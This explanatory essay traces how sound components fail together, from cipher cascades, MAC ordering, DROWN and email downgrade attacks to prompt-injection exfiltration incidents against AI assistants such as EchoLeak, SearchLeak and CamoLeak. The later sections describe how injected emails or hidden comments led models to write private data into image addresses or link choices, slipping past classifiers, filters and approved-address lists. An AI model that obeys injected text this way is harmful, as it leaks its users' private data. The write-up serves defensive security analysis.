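People who interpret Efail differently disagree first about whether layers that are each sound can be unsound together. Those who blame the parts expect every failure of the whole to trace back to a defective part. This is hard to test in most fields because nobody can say exactly what a sound part is. Cryptographers can, because they define what an attacker may do and what counts as success. They then prove that a combination is safe or construct one that isn't. Their results depend on conditions, which people often leave out when they repeat the results.

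### Encrypting a message twice

Even the simplest combination, encrypting a message and then encrypting the result, can fail. A stream cipher XORs the message with a long string of bits computed from the key. Applying it twice with the same key gives back the original message, because the second XOR undoes the first.

Cryptographers use "cascade" only for a chain of ciphers with independent keys. In 1985 Even and Goldreich published a theorem that a cascade is at least as hard to break as any cipher in it. Maurer and Massey retrace the argument in *Cascade Ciphers* (1993), which turns an attack on the cascade into an attack on one of its ciphers.

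Suppose an attacker has a method for breaking a cascade of two ciphers and wants to break only the second cipher. She makes up a key for the first cipher and treats her ciphertext as the output of the whole cascade. Since she knows the made-up key, she can convert any examples she has for the second cipher into examples for the cascade. Her method then recovers the cascade's input message, and encrypting that message with the first cipher produces the text she wanted. She can attack the first cipher similarly by making up a key for the second. So if either cipher is unbreakable, the cascade is too.

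Maurer and Massey noticed that Even and Goldreich's argument holds only if the attacker doesn't use knowledge of what messages usually look like, such as how often each letter occurs in English. Even and Goldreich had not stated this condition. The message at the start of the pretended cascade is whatever the made-up key produces, so it won't look like English, and a method that relies on the patterns of English won't find it. Most successful attacks in the history of codebreaking have used such knowledge, and Maurer and Massey call the condition "uninterestingly restrictive".

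Their counterexample has a four-letter alphabet and a sender who sends only A or B. Each cipher has two equally likely keys, and the sender uses a key once.

| Cipher | Key | A becomes | B becomes | C becomes | D becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | C | D | A | B |
| Weak | 1 | C | D | B | A |
| Strong | 0 | C | D | A | B |
| Strong | 1 | D | C | A | B |

The weak cipher gives this sender no protection, because it turns A into C and B into D whichever key he picks. The strong cipher protects him perfectly, because either letter is equally likely to become C or D. If he applies the weak cipher and then the strong one, the strong cipher receives only C or D, and it always turns C into A and D into B. The cascade therefore sends A as A and B as B, so an eavesdropper can read every message, although she would have learned nothing if he had used the strong cipher alone.

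Reversing the order fixes this. The strong cipher's output is then C or D at random, the weak cipher turns it into A or B at random, and the eavesdropper again learns nothing. Maurer and Massey proved that, in general, a cascade is at least as hard to break as its first cipher. Giving the attacker every key except the first can't make her task harder, and she still has to break the first cipher. The other keys don't help her do that, because they are independent of the first and she could have made up similar keys herself. The proof assumes that running the ciphers takes little work compared with breaking them, and that the attacker works with whole blocks of text.

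Some ciphers commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. Any of them can then count as the first, so the cascade is at least as strong as its strongest cipher. Stream ciphers commute because XOR does. Maurer and Massey suggested combining several stream ciphers, each built on a different principle, so that the cascade could fail only if every principle failed. Dung and Mai similarly advised combining alignment techniques that fail under different conditions, but they had no comparable proof.

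Two layers of encryption can be at least as strong as one and still be hardly any stronger. DES, an old standard cipher, has 56-bit keys. An attacker who knows one message and its ciphertext can break double encryption with DES in about 2⁵⁷ steps, far fewer than the 2¹¹² needed to try every pair of keys. She encrypts the message with all 2⁵⁶ possible first keys, decrypts the ciphertext with all 2⁵⁶ possible second keys, and looks for a match. This is roughly twice the work of breaking one layer, though it also needs an enormous amount of storage. Other constructions do gain strength from layering. *Computational Indistinguishability*, a paper on security amplification, obtains a large gain for block ciphers by adding random offsets at the two ends of a cascade.

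The four-letter example shows that an extra layer can be harmful, not just useless. It doesn't show two sound layers failing together, because the weak cipher gave this sender no protection on its own, and Maurer and Massey designed that cipher to undo the strong one.

### Three ways to add an integrity check

Combining encryption with an integrity check is a better test, because each can fully meet its definition of soundness. Encryption is sound here if an attacker who can have messages of her choice encrypted still can't tell which of two messages a new ciphertext contains. An integrity check is sound if an attacker who has seen tags for messages of her choice can't produce a valid tag for another message.

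Three widely used internet protocols each combined encryption and authentication differently. SSL protected web traffic, IPsec protects connections between networks, and SSH protects remote logins. Below, x is the message, Enc encrypts and MAC computes the tag.

| Protocol | Order | What the sender transmits |
|---|---|---|
| IPsec | Encrypt, then compute a tag on the ciphertext | Enc(x), MAC(Enc(x)) |
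| SSL | Compute a tag on the message, then encrypt both | Enc(x, MAC(x)) |
| SSH | Encrypt the message and compute a tag on it separately | Enc(x), MAC(x) |

Bellare and Namprempre (2000), in *Authenticated Encryption*, compared the three orders of encrypting and authenticating, giving a proof or a counterexample for each kind of security they considered. Only encrypting first was safe with every pair of sound parts. In that order the recipient checks the tag before decrypting. If the attacker has changed the ciphertext, the recipient rejects it at that point, so his reaction can't reveal anything about the secret. The attacker can only eavesdrop, which the encryption already protects against.

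SSH's order has an obvious weakness. A sound tag must be hard to forge, but the definition allows it to reveal part of the message it was computed on.

The problem with SSL's order is less obvious. *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications* (Krawczyk, 2001) demonstrates it with a cipher that writes each bit of the message as two bits. A 0 becomes 00, and a 1 becomes 01 or 10, as the sender chooses. The pair 11 is invalid. The sender then XORs the result with a random string, so an eavesdropper learns nothing.

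Suppose the attacker flips both bits of one encrypted pair and sends the message on. If the original bit was 1, the pair changes from 01 to 10 or the reverse, which still means 1, so the decoded message is unchanged, its tag is correct, and the recipient accepts it. If the original bit was 0, the pair becomes 11 and the recipient reports an error. The attacker learns the bit by seeing whether the recipient accepts the message. If a program sends the same password at every login, the attacker can recover it one bit at a time.

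This happens with perfect encryption and a perfect integrity check. Krawczyk remarks that in a sense the check "just makes things worse", because a failed check is easier for an outsider to notice than a slightly garbled message.

The leak was already in Krawczyk's cipher, since the same attack works without any tag. The check failed to close it. His definition of sound encryption covered attackers who listen and choose messages, but not attackers who alter ciphertext and watch what happens. A stricter definition would have excluded the cipher, but he chose the weaker one because the common encryption methods of the time, including CBC, didn't meet the stricter one.

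Krawczyk also proved that SSL's order is safe with CBC or with an ordinary stream cipher, so his attack did not work on the versions of SSL then in use. But he considered this safety fragile. With CBC, for example, encrypting the message and its tag separately instead of together makes the scheme insecure. He conceded that nobody would naturally choose his bit-doubling cipher, but said that programmers often encode text before encrypting it, for instance to hide its length.

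### When the rule is right and the standard is wrong

Engineers took a simple rule from this research: encrypt first, then compute the tag. An international standard, ISO 19772, adopted the rule and cited Bellare and Namprempre. *Reconsidering Generic Composition*, by Namprempre, Rogaway and Shrimpton, reports that the standard's version was still trivial to break.

The mistake concerned the starting value that CBC mixes into the first block of a message. The tag didn't cover this value, and the standard didn't require it to be random. An attacker could therefore change the first block of the decrypted message, as the Efail team did with "Content-type", without invalidating the tag. The standard kept the order of steps from the original proof but not its definition of the ciphertext, which included the starting value. ISO was revising the scheme in response when the paper appeared.

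Namprempre and colleagues then examined 160 ways of building authenticated encryption from the kind of encryption that standards provide. Eight were always secure if their parts were sound, two more were secure with weaker guarantees, two remained unresolved, and the other 148 were meaningless or wrong. Of 20 further candidates built from a slightly different kind of encryption, three were secure. Berti, Pereira and Peters, in a later *Reconsidering Generic Composition*, reported that 12 of the 180 schemes were secure, 164 were insecure and 4 were unresolved, although the figures above add up to 13 secure schemes.

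Since the 148 include combinations that make no sense, the count doesn't measure how often a competent engineer would choose badly. Some of the secure schemes compute a tag before encrypting, so "encrypt first" is a result about particular kinds of parts rather than a general rule. Namprempre and colleagues also assume that a recipient reports every failed decryption with the same error message. Their proofs don't cover a program that reports one error for bad formatting and another for a bad tag, even if it performs every step in the right order.

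### A definition that survives combination

These results all concern a few parts that one designer combines. A protocol on the internet runs alongside thousands of others that its designer has never heard of, and a proof that it is secure on its own may give little assurance that it is secure alongside them.

In *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols*, Canetti illustrates the danger with a protocol that two people use to agree on a secret key. He adds one instruction to a secure version of this protocol, which is to answer "yes" to any message containing the correct key and "no" to any other message. This does no harm as long as the protocol runs alone, because an attacker has practically no chance of guessing the key.

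Then the two people use the key k to encrypt an order to a broker, which is either "buy" or "sell". The attacker sees the ciphertext c = k ⊕ "buy" or c = k ⊕ "sell". She computes c ⊕ "buy" and sends it in as a guess at the key. If the order was "buy", she gets

k ⊕ "buy" ⊕ "buy" = k

and the answer is "yes". If it was "sell", the answer is "no". She has read the order, although the encryption is perfect and the key agreement was secure by the usual definition. This is a new failure path in the full sense, since nobody could exploit the extra instruction until someone used the key.

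Another of Canetti's examples is a sealed-bid auction. Each bidder publishes a commitment, which is a number that hides the bid but prevents the bidder from changing it later. In one well-known scheme, the commitment to a bid x is

c = gˣ · hʳ

where g and h are public values and r is a random number that the bidder keeps secret. A rival who multiplies c by g gets a valid commitment to x + 1. He still has no idea what x is. When the honest bidder reveals x and r, the rival reveals x + 1 and the same r, and wins by one. The scheme kept the bid hidden and kept it fixed, which was all that its definition required. The auction also needed the bids to be independent of each other, and no one had written that requirement down.

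*Universally Composable Security* (Canetti 2001) proposed a definition of security meant to cover such surprises in advance. It compares a real protocol with an ideal process in which a perfectly trustworthy person does the job. For key agreement, this person picks a random key and hands it privately to both parties. The real protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more damage to it than to the ideal process.

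Earlier definitions had used the same idea. Canetti's contribution was to add an environment, which stands for everything else in the world, including other protocols, the users and other attackers. The environment supplies the inputs, sees the outputs and can exchange information with the attacker at any moment while the protocol runs. Write π for the protocol and F for the ideal process. Then π is universally composable if, for every attacker A on π, there is an attacker S on F such that every environment E satisfies

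Pr[E outputs 1 with π and A] ≈ Pr[E outputs 1 with F and S]

where ≈ means that the difference is negligible. In other words, nothing in the outside world can tell the real protocol from the ideal one.

The key agreement with the extra instruction fails this test. The environment sees the agreed key, so it can have the attacker submit either that key or a random string. The real protocol returns "yes" for the key and "no" for the random string. In the ideal process, S doesn't know the key, so it can't reliably fake these answers.

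Such a strict definition makes it possible to prove that if a larger system is secure when it relies on the ideal process F, it remains secure when its builders replace F with π. The rest of the system can be counted as part of the environment, so if the replacement made a noticeable difference, that environment could tell π from F, which the definition rules out. The builders can then replace further copies of F one at a time.

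For some tasks, no protocol can meet the definition without extra assumptions, such as a random string that everyone trusts. The theorem's basic version also requires the separate runs of a protocol to share nothing. Runs that share a long-term key need extended theorems, which Canetti leaves to other papers. In *Careful with Composition*, Ristenpart, Shacham and Shrimpton (2011) showed that a different composition theorem does not apply to every system, although cryptographers widely believed it did. They found a scheme for auditing stored data that was provably secure with an idealised hash function but easy to break with typical real ones, even though the theorem seemed to allow their use.

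Universal composability would not have prevented direct exfiltration either. The theorem transfers security from a system with ideal encryption to the same system with real encryption. An email program that puts decrypted text into the address of a remote picture leaks that text even with ideal encryption, so the theorem could not have shown that the program was secure with real encryption.

### How an obsolete protocol exposed a modern one

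In practice, runs often share a long-term key. In 2016 this led to DROWN, an attack in which one method of encryption exposed text protected by another.

TLS, the successor to SSL, protects most web traffic. Its ancestor SSLv2, from the 1990s, had serious flaws. Wagner and Schneier wrote in 1996 that their attacks on SSLv2 would become irrelevant once servers stopped accepting it. Twenty years later, up-to-date browsers no longer used SSLv2, but many servers still accepted it. This seemed harmless because there was no SSLv2 traffic to steal.

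*DROWN* (Aviram and colleagues, 2016) showed that a server's support for SSLv2 can endanger TLS connections that rely on the same private key. In the connections it attacks, the browser picks a secret and encrypts it with the server's public key using RSA. The attacker records this ciphertext. Because basic RSA is malleable, she can alter the ciphertext in useful ways and send the altered copies to a server that accepts SSLv2 and has the same private key. From the replies, she can tell which copies decrypt to something in the right format, and with enough replies she can work out the original secret. The attack works without the victim's browser using SSLv2 or the attacker learning the private key.

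Servers already had a defence against attacks of this type, which date from 1998. A server that received a badly formatted secret made up a random one and carried on, so that the attacker couldn't tell the difference. In SSLv2 this defence helped the attacker. An SSLv2 server replied immediately with data encrypted under the secret, and the protocol allowed secrets so short that she could find them by trying every possibility. If she sent the same ciphertext twice, a genuine secret stayed the same and a made-up one changed, so she could tell whether the secret she had sent was correctly formatted.

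To decrypt one TLS connection, the attacker had to record about 1,000 of them and make 40,000 connections to the SSLv2 server. The computation took less than eight hours and cost $440 on rented machines. A flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, allowed a version of the attack that took about a minute on one ordinary processor.

Aviram and colleagues scanned the internet and found that 17% of servers offering encrypted web pages, about 6 million, supported SSLv2, but 33%, or 11.5 million, were vulnerable. So at least 5.5 million of the vulnerable servers didn't accept SSLv2 themselves. They were at risk because another machine, such as the same organisation's mail server, accepted it and used the same key. An administrator could have inspected one of these web servers thoroughly and found nothing wrong. By 2019 the vulnerable share had fallen to an estimated 1.2%.

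SSLv2 was a bad protocol, so DROWN is not an example of two sound methods failing together. TLS also contributed by keeping the old RSA format that made the attack possible. Still, the case closely fits the definition of a new failure path, because SSLv2 endangered people who had never used it. Turning off SSLv2 on every machine that held the key removed the path, and so did giving those machines a different key.

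### Downgrades in OpenPGP and CMS

Encrypted email had a similar problem inside a single standard. The Efail team could get around the MDC with a downgrade because OpenPGP's older and newer message types both used the session key directly and encrypted the text in almost the same way. Trevor Perrin had pointed this out to the standard's developers in 2002, and Jonas Magazinius described a working form of the downgrade in 2015.

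Falko Strenzke and Johannes Roth showed in *Legacy Encryption Downgrade Attacks against LibrePGP and CMS* (2024) that authenticated encryption, which was supposed to end such attacks, hadn't entirely done so. LibrePGP is a variant of OpenPGP that GnuPG's developers support, and CMS is the general message format on which S/MIME is built. Both offered authenticated encryption, but with the same key that an older method would use.

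GCM, a common form of authenticated encryption available in CMS, shows why that matters. It encrypts a block P as

C = P ⊕ E(t)

where E is the cipher's encryption step and t is a counter value that an outsider can work out. An attacker who guesses that the block says P can compute C ⊕ P, which equals E(t) if she is right. She can't check this without the key. But if the recipient's program decrypts C ⊕ P as part of an old CBC message under the same key, the cipher's decryption step turns E(t) back into t. She recognises t, and her guess is confirmed. GCM's tag doesn't stop her, because the old message type has no place for a tag and the program doesn't look for one.

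The attack is much harder to carry out than Efail. It works on blocks with few possible contents, such as a yes or a no, and the attacker has to see what the old method produced. That could happen if the recipient replied to a garbled message and quoted it, or if an automated system revealed something about the result. But the attack is stronger evidence about combinations than DROWN. The authenticated encryption was sound by itself. A sender who chose it got less than its full protection because the recipient's program still accepted an older method.

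### A different key for each method

Strenzke and Roth's remedy is key separation, which means that no two methods ever use the same key. The sender and the recipient can still share a single secret K. Each method computes its own key from K and a label:

K₁ = KDF(K, "method 1")  
K₂ = KDF(K, "method 2")

KDF is a key derivation function, designed so that its outputs look random and unrelated to anyone who doesn't know K. If an attacker relabels a message from one method to the other, the recipient's program derives the wrong key and gets noise unrelated to the text. Krawczyk's account of secure channels already included this step, with one derived key for encryption and another for the tag.

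If an old method uses K directly and can't be changed, only the new method needs to derive its key from K. The 2024 OpenPGP standard does this for its authenticated messages, and a 2025 addition to CMS allows it. RSA keys like those DROWN exploited aren't derived from a shared secret, so a server needs a separate key pair and certificate for each protocol. OpenSSL's developers instead made the vulnerable configuration impossible.

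Key derivation adds almost no overhead, but it has to be in place before anyone sends a message, so it doesn't protect messages already encrypted under a shared key. It also doesn't help if an attacker persuades the sender to use the old method.

### What a safe combination needs

These proofs depend mainly on independent keys. When keys are independent, an attacker's extra knowledge about one layer doesn't help attack another, which is the central step in Maurer and Massey's theorem. Designers can easily meet this condition by separating keys, and the lack of key separation explains both DROWN and the downgrades.

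The recipient must also finish checking the message before using any of it, because the proof for encrypting first assumes that he rejects altered ciphertext before its contents can affect what he does. The proof doesn't cover a program that releases decrypted text and reports the failed check afterwards, even if the program computes every tag correctly. The theory doesn't settle Green's dispute with GnuPG's developers, since it requires some program to hold the text back before the display acts on it but doesn't specify which one.

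The hardest condition to meet is a stated contract, which describes what each layer provides and what it assumes about neighbouring layers. Canetti's ideal process is one such contract. ISO 19772 failed because it relied on a theorem without keeping the theorem's assumption about the starting value, and the auction failed because the commitment scheme's contract omitted something the auction needed. Direct exfiltration also resulted from a missing contract, since nothing required the code assembling the message to keep decrypted text separate from the attacker's text.

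Sound layers can make an unsound whole if "sound" means that each layer meets a definition that ignores its surroundings. Canetti's theorem shows that a strict enough definition can prevent this for many cryptographic tasks, which supports blaming the parts. But people learned which requirements the older definitions lacked only from failures like the auction, which they found by examining the parts together.

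## Whether AI assistants leak where their parts meet

Direct exfiltration worked because the vulnerable email programs did not keep decrypted text separate from a stranger's text. An AI assistant that reads its user's mail is designed to put the stranger's email and the user's private files in one context, the text the model works from when it writes an answer, because a useful answer may draw on both. If displaying that answer makes a program contact an outside address, the assistant can leak private text in much the same way.

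### The first picture leaks

Chatbots usually write their answers in Markdown, a notation that the display turns into headings, links and pictures. To include a picture, the model writes the picture's address. An attacker who gets a prompt injection into the context can make the model write an address that contains part of the conversation. The user's browser then leaks that part when it requests the picture.

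Researchers had found this flaw in several chatbots by 2023. According to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*, Microsoft fixed it in Bing Chat and Anthropic fixed it in Claude, while OpenAI declined to fix it in ChatGPT. The same post rates the flaw as only medium in the Azure playground because the playground did not yet have features that could bring outside content into the chat. So how dangerous the display was depended on what else the company had connected to the model.

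In *GitHub Copilot Chat*, Simon Willison, a programmer who collects such cases, describes a later one in GitHub's assistant for programmers and lists ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM as earlier examples. GitHub fixed its leak by blocking pictures from untrusted domains. Several other companies also came to rely on lists of approved addresses, and many of the later leaks went through an approved address.

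### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into programs such as Outlook and Teams. To answer a question, it searches the mail and files its user can open and adds what it finds to the model's context. In January 2025 Aim Labs, a security research team, showed that an outsider could steal some of this data by sending the user one email. The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, became known as EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public information, without repeating it.

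The victim didn't have to open the email. It stayed in his mailbox until he asked Copilot a question and the search happened to retrieve it. The model then followed the instructions in the email and wrote private text into the address of a picture, and the display requested the picture from that address.

Microsoft had put three safeguards along this route. A classifier checked outside text for prompt injections, but it missed the attacker's email because the email read like an ordinary request to a human colleague. A filter removed outside links from the model's answers, but it recognised only one of the ways to write a link in Markdown. The last safeguard was a content security policy, a list of addresses from which the browser may load material for a page. It blocked the attacker's server but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that fetches web content for previews. The browser contacted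 that service, which then contacted the attacker's server.

Each component relied on an earlier one to deal with the danger. The model treated the retrieved email as something it could act on, the display accepted the filtered answer, and the browser accepted any address on the list. The Teams service fetched what the browser requested and had no way to detect that a stranger's email had led to the request.

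Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to do anything, and published an advisory on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips pictures and the overlooked type of link from outside material. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft runs the service, so it could look for past misuse more easily than anyone could after Efail, when the traces would have been scattered across private mailboxes.

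EchoLeak stands out mainly for its reach, because one email could expose an organisation's internal files. Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling it the first known case of someone using prompt injection to take data from an AI system in public use. Researchers had demonstrated leaks from such systems since 2023, and no criminal is known to have used EchoLeak.

The official record of the flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, classifies it as one where a component passes on unsafe output "used by a downstream component". This fits a failure between components well, but the class covers most kinds of injection, so the classification is weak evidence about the cause.

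### EchoLeak beside Efail

Reddy and Gujral don't mention Efail, and a search found no published comparison between Efail and assistant leaks. The comparison below is therefore an inference.

| | Direct exfiltration in Efail | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Secret content | The decrypted text of a stolen message | Mail and files that Copilot retrieved for its user |
| Untrusted content | The parts the attacker placed around the message | An email from an outsider |
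| Where they mix | The page that the email program assembles | The model's context |
| Outward channel | A request for a remote picture | A request for a remote picture, passed on by Teams |
| Missing boundary | Between the decrypted part and the other parts | Between text to read and instructions to follow |

EchoLeak closely resembles Efail, but its attacker needed less access to begin with. An Efail attacker could recover only encrypted messages she had already copied, while an EchoLeak attacker needed only the victim's email address and could in principle reach anything Copilot could retrieve for the victim.

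In Efail, a vulnerable email program joined the parts mechanically, so the attack worked whenever the programs and settings were right. In EchoLeak, the model had to follow the attacker's instructions, which it might not do every time. When it did, it wrote a complete, correctly formed picture address with the secret already inside, so there was nothing left open for Thunderbird's Efail repair to close.

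EchoLeak also got past more safeguards. Most of the email programs that leaked through direct exfiltration had nothing that checked the boundary between message parts, while Copilot had a classifier, a filter and an approved-address list. These three had no obvious weakness in common, but the researchers found a separate gap in each, one after another.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, attributes the leak to a combination he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. He expects this kind of attack on any system with all three, and his explanation doesn't refer to the safeguards. On this account EchoLeak is a new failure path, since removing any one of the three would have closed it.

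### Approved addresses that pass data on

An approved-address list controls which servers the browser contacts, but not what those servers do next. A year after EchoLeak, another attack on Copilot used the same kind of gap to get data out. The security company Varonis found the attack in Copilot's search page for businesses and describes how it worked in *SearchLeak* (2026).

The victim had to click a link, but it led to a genuine Microsoft address. The link opened the search page with the attacker's words already entered as the query, and Copilot treated them as a request from the user. Labelling outside emails as untrusted would not have helped, because the attacker's text arrived in the place meant for the user's words.

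Microsoft had a filter that turned any web code in the answer into harmless plain text, but only after the model had finished writing. The display showed the answer as the model wrote it, so the browser requested the picture before the filter acted. GnuPG similarly released decrypted text before it had finished checking it, so in both cases a check that worked correctly could still come too late.

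The approved-address list then allowed the browser to contact Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing can analyse a picture at any address a user supplies, and Bing's own servers fetch the picture. The address here pointed to the attacker's server and contained the stolen text, so Bing's request delivered the text to her. Varonis demonstrated the attack by taking the subject line of an email, which sometimes contains a login code.

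Microsoft's advisory of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the flaw critical, although its score on the common scale is only 6.5 out of 10. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* attributes the lower score to the click the attack required. The advisory lists no known exploitation and describes the flaw as fully mitigated, but doesn't explain the repair. Varonis advises companies to clean answers when displaying them and to review any approved address whose server fetches other addresses on request.

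Varonis considers all three weaknesses necessary. Without the prefilled search, the attacker couldn't have controlled the answer. Without the delay, the filter would have neutralised the picture, and without Bing, the list would have blocked the request. This supports the view that the combination was at fault. But Varonis also calls the delay and the Bing relay well-known types of web flaw, and fixing any one of the three weaknesses would have stopped this attack. One could therefore also reasonably blame the parts and call SearchLeak three ordinary bugs.

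In December 2026, Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026), written for the security company Cato Networks, described three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, one of which again used Bing. Like EchoLeak, they began with an email that the victim didn't need to open. In the Bing attack, the browser sent the data out in a picture address, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the other two used a link to a saved file and code that Copilot ran. Microsoft patched all three between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks. The dates suggest that the June repair had not closed every route through Bing.

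An approved server can also leak data by storing it. The email assistant Superhuman allowed pictures from Google Docs, and the same Google address hosts forms that anyone can create. Researchers at PromptArmor, another security company, got the assistant to submit private emails to their own form by presenting the submission as a picture. One answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails. According to Willison's *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*, Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

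He describes a similar problem in two assistants that can act on a user's files. By default, Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only a short list of addresses, but the list included Anthropic's service for developers. An attacker could have Claude upload the victim's files there under the attacker's account and collect them later. The default list for Google's programming tool Antigravity included a public site that logs incoming requests, so whoever set up a log there could read anything sent to it.

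Salesforce's list was out of date and still approved a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers at Noma Security registered the domain, and Salesforce's assistant sent customer data to it. Salesforce corrected the list and added a second mechanism that stops the assistant from producing links to untrusted addresses. This flaw was an administrative mistake in a single component, whereas Superhuman's list included a genuine Google address that did more than Superhuman had assumed.

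### GitHub's picture proxy

The clearest case of a protective component carrying data out comes from GitHub's Copilot Chat. The assistant answers questions about software projects and can read whatever its user can read, including private code. In June 2025 a researcher at Legit Security found that he could hide instructions for Copilot in the description of a proposed change to a project. GitHub lets people write comments there that don't appear on the page, but Copilot still read them when another user asked about the change.

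Legit Security's *CamoLeak* explains why the usual picture leak failed at first. GitHub's list allowed pictures only from GitHub's own addresses. To show pictures from other sites, GitHub runs a proxy called Camo. It fetches each picture and passes it on, so the reader's browser never contacts the other site. According to SecurityWeek, the proxy checks a signature on each address before fetching anything. Only GitHub can produce the signature, so neither an attacker nor an AI model can put stolen text into a new address and have Camo accept it.

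The signature shows that GitHub created the address, but it doesn't restrict which signed addresses a page requests or in what order. The researcher had GitHub sign a set of picture addresses in advance, so every signature was valid. The model then spelled out private text through its choice of pictures, and his server received the requests in order. He used this method to obtain the description of an undisclosed security flaw from a private project.

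A little arithmetic shows why fixed addresses don't prevent this. If an attacker has *k* prepared addresses, then *n* requests can carry up to

n × log₂ k bits

With 64 addresses, each request carries six bits. A six-digit security code contains about 20 bits, so four requests are enough to leak it. With only two addresses, it takes 20 requests. Even a single address can carry one bit, because the assistant either requests it or doesn't. Microsoft (2025), describing its defenses against prompt injection, mentions this kind of signal as a possible leak when an attacker can observe whether an assistant has used a tool.

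Legit Security rates the flaw's severity at 9.6 out of 10 and mentions no real misuse. By 14 August 2025, GitHub had fixed it by turning off all images in Copilot Chat. Users lost a feature, but GitHub no longer had to predict what every approved image address could do.

Reddy and Gujral recommend a signed image proxy and expect it to block leaks through automatically loaded images. They call that prediction theoretical, and CamoLeak is evidence against relying on it. But their proxy's signed addresses would also expire, which could make addresses prepared in advance harder to use.

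Like a display, a tool can leak information through the model's choices. To keep Claude from making up web addresses, Anthropic designed its tool for reading web pages to open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had exploited the permission to follow links on opened pages. Paul's website offered Claude a series of links, and Claude's choices among them revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem, and it stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched.

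### Whether a safety layer was the cause

Removing any of Microsoft's three safeguards would have made the EchoLeak attack easier. The safeguards failed to block a path that other components had opened. The display of pictures in an answer, the Teams preview service and Bing's picture search are all ordinary features. Efail's direct exfiltration attack also used ordinary features.

Whether Camo caused the leak at GitHub depends on what you compare it with. The proxy was an improvement over letting browsers load pictures directly from other sites, which would have made stealing data easier. But it created a new failure path compared with showing no outside pictures, because with GitHub's strict list and no proxy, Copilot Chat couldn't have loaded the attacker's pictures. GitHub had added the proxy so that people could use outside pictures with less risk, which makes it partly a safeguard and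 partly a feature.

These cases also complicate Microsoft's distinction between probabilistic and deterministic defenses. A probabilistic defense, such as a classifier, makes an attack less likely to succeed, while a deterministic one guarantees that a particular attack will fail, whatever the model writes. Microsoft doesn't expect to catch every prompt injection, so it relies on deterministic blocks to prevent harm from those that get through. That is sensible, but the guarantee covers only what the rule describes. In both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the browser enforced the approved-address list exactly, but the list rested on a wrong assumption about what Teams and Bing would do with a request.

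Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. He recommends removing one of the trifecta's three ingredients completely, and generally finds the ability to send data out the easiest to remove. This appears to be harder than it sounds when a product still needs to show pictures or open web pages. Researchers keep finding ways to get data out of Copilot, including one called CoSnitch, which TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported in August 2026. A flawed design would explain the repeated discoveries, though a popular product also attracts more researchers.

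Protective modes can also fail to cover a display feature. Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that chats could leak through web-page previews in the desktop app, even in Lockdown Mode, until OpenAI fixed this in September 2026.

One of the cases Willison collected involves email, as Efail did. In May 2026 he described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an assistant that could send messages to its user's inbox without asking for approval. The messages could contain pictures from outside servers, so opening one could send private data to an attacker, even though the user was the only recipient. The permission check covered who received the message, but nothing checked what the message would load when the user opened it.

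## Whether safeguards themselves open new ways to fail

In most of the Copilot leaks, the safeguards failed to stop an attack that would have been even easier without them. A safeguard causes a failure in a stricter sense if removing it would prevent the failure. GitHub's image proxy was a borderline case. Other cases are clearer, though in some of them one protection only cancels another and creates no new danger.

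### Defenses that undo each other in training

A company that fears theft of its AI model can watermark it by training it to give odd, prearranged answers to a few secret inputs. If a rival's model gives the same answers, it is probably a copy. The company may also use adversarial training, which teaches a model to answer correctly even when someone has slightly altered the input to fool it. This makes the model more robust but tends to erase the odd answers, so the company can't prove the model is its own.

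In 2023, Szyller and Asokan studied such clashes by combining each of two defenses, adversarial training and differential privacy, with three ways of proving ownership. Differential privacy adds noise during training to hide whose data the model learned from. According to the summary in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024), three of the six pairs conflicted. Both defenses damaged watermarks in the model, and adversarial training also damaged watermarks in the training data. Differential privacy left the data watermarks working, apparently because the marked examples looked ordinary enough. Fingerprinting, which identifies a model by features it already has, worked acceptably with both defenses.

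The watermark conflict meets the strict test because the watermark would survive if the company skipped adversarial training. But the company is no more exposed to theft than it would be without a watermark.

Other combinations do more damage. *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2024) surveys how a defense against one risk can raise or lower others. For example, developers may remove unusual records from the training data in case an attacker planted them. This can remove too many records about minority groups and make the model more biased. Adversarial training may also make it easier for an attacker to work out what data a model learned from.

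Duddu and colleagues trace conflicts between defenses to two causes. A later defense may remove something an earlier one relied on, or it may overwrite the earlier one's changes. For example, the secret answers in a watermark are technically a backdoor, which is normally a kind of attack, so a later defense against attacks tends to remove them.

Their method for predicting conflicts checks for these causes in turn. If the two defenses act at the same stage, such as during training, it predicts a conflict when the second one changes the whole model or the whole dataset. If they act at different stages, it predicts a conflict when the first relies on a weakness that the second reduces. Otherwise, it predicts they will be compatible.

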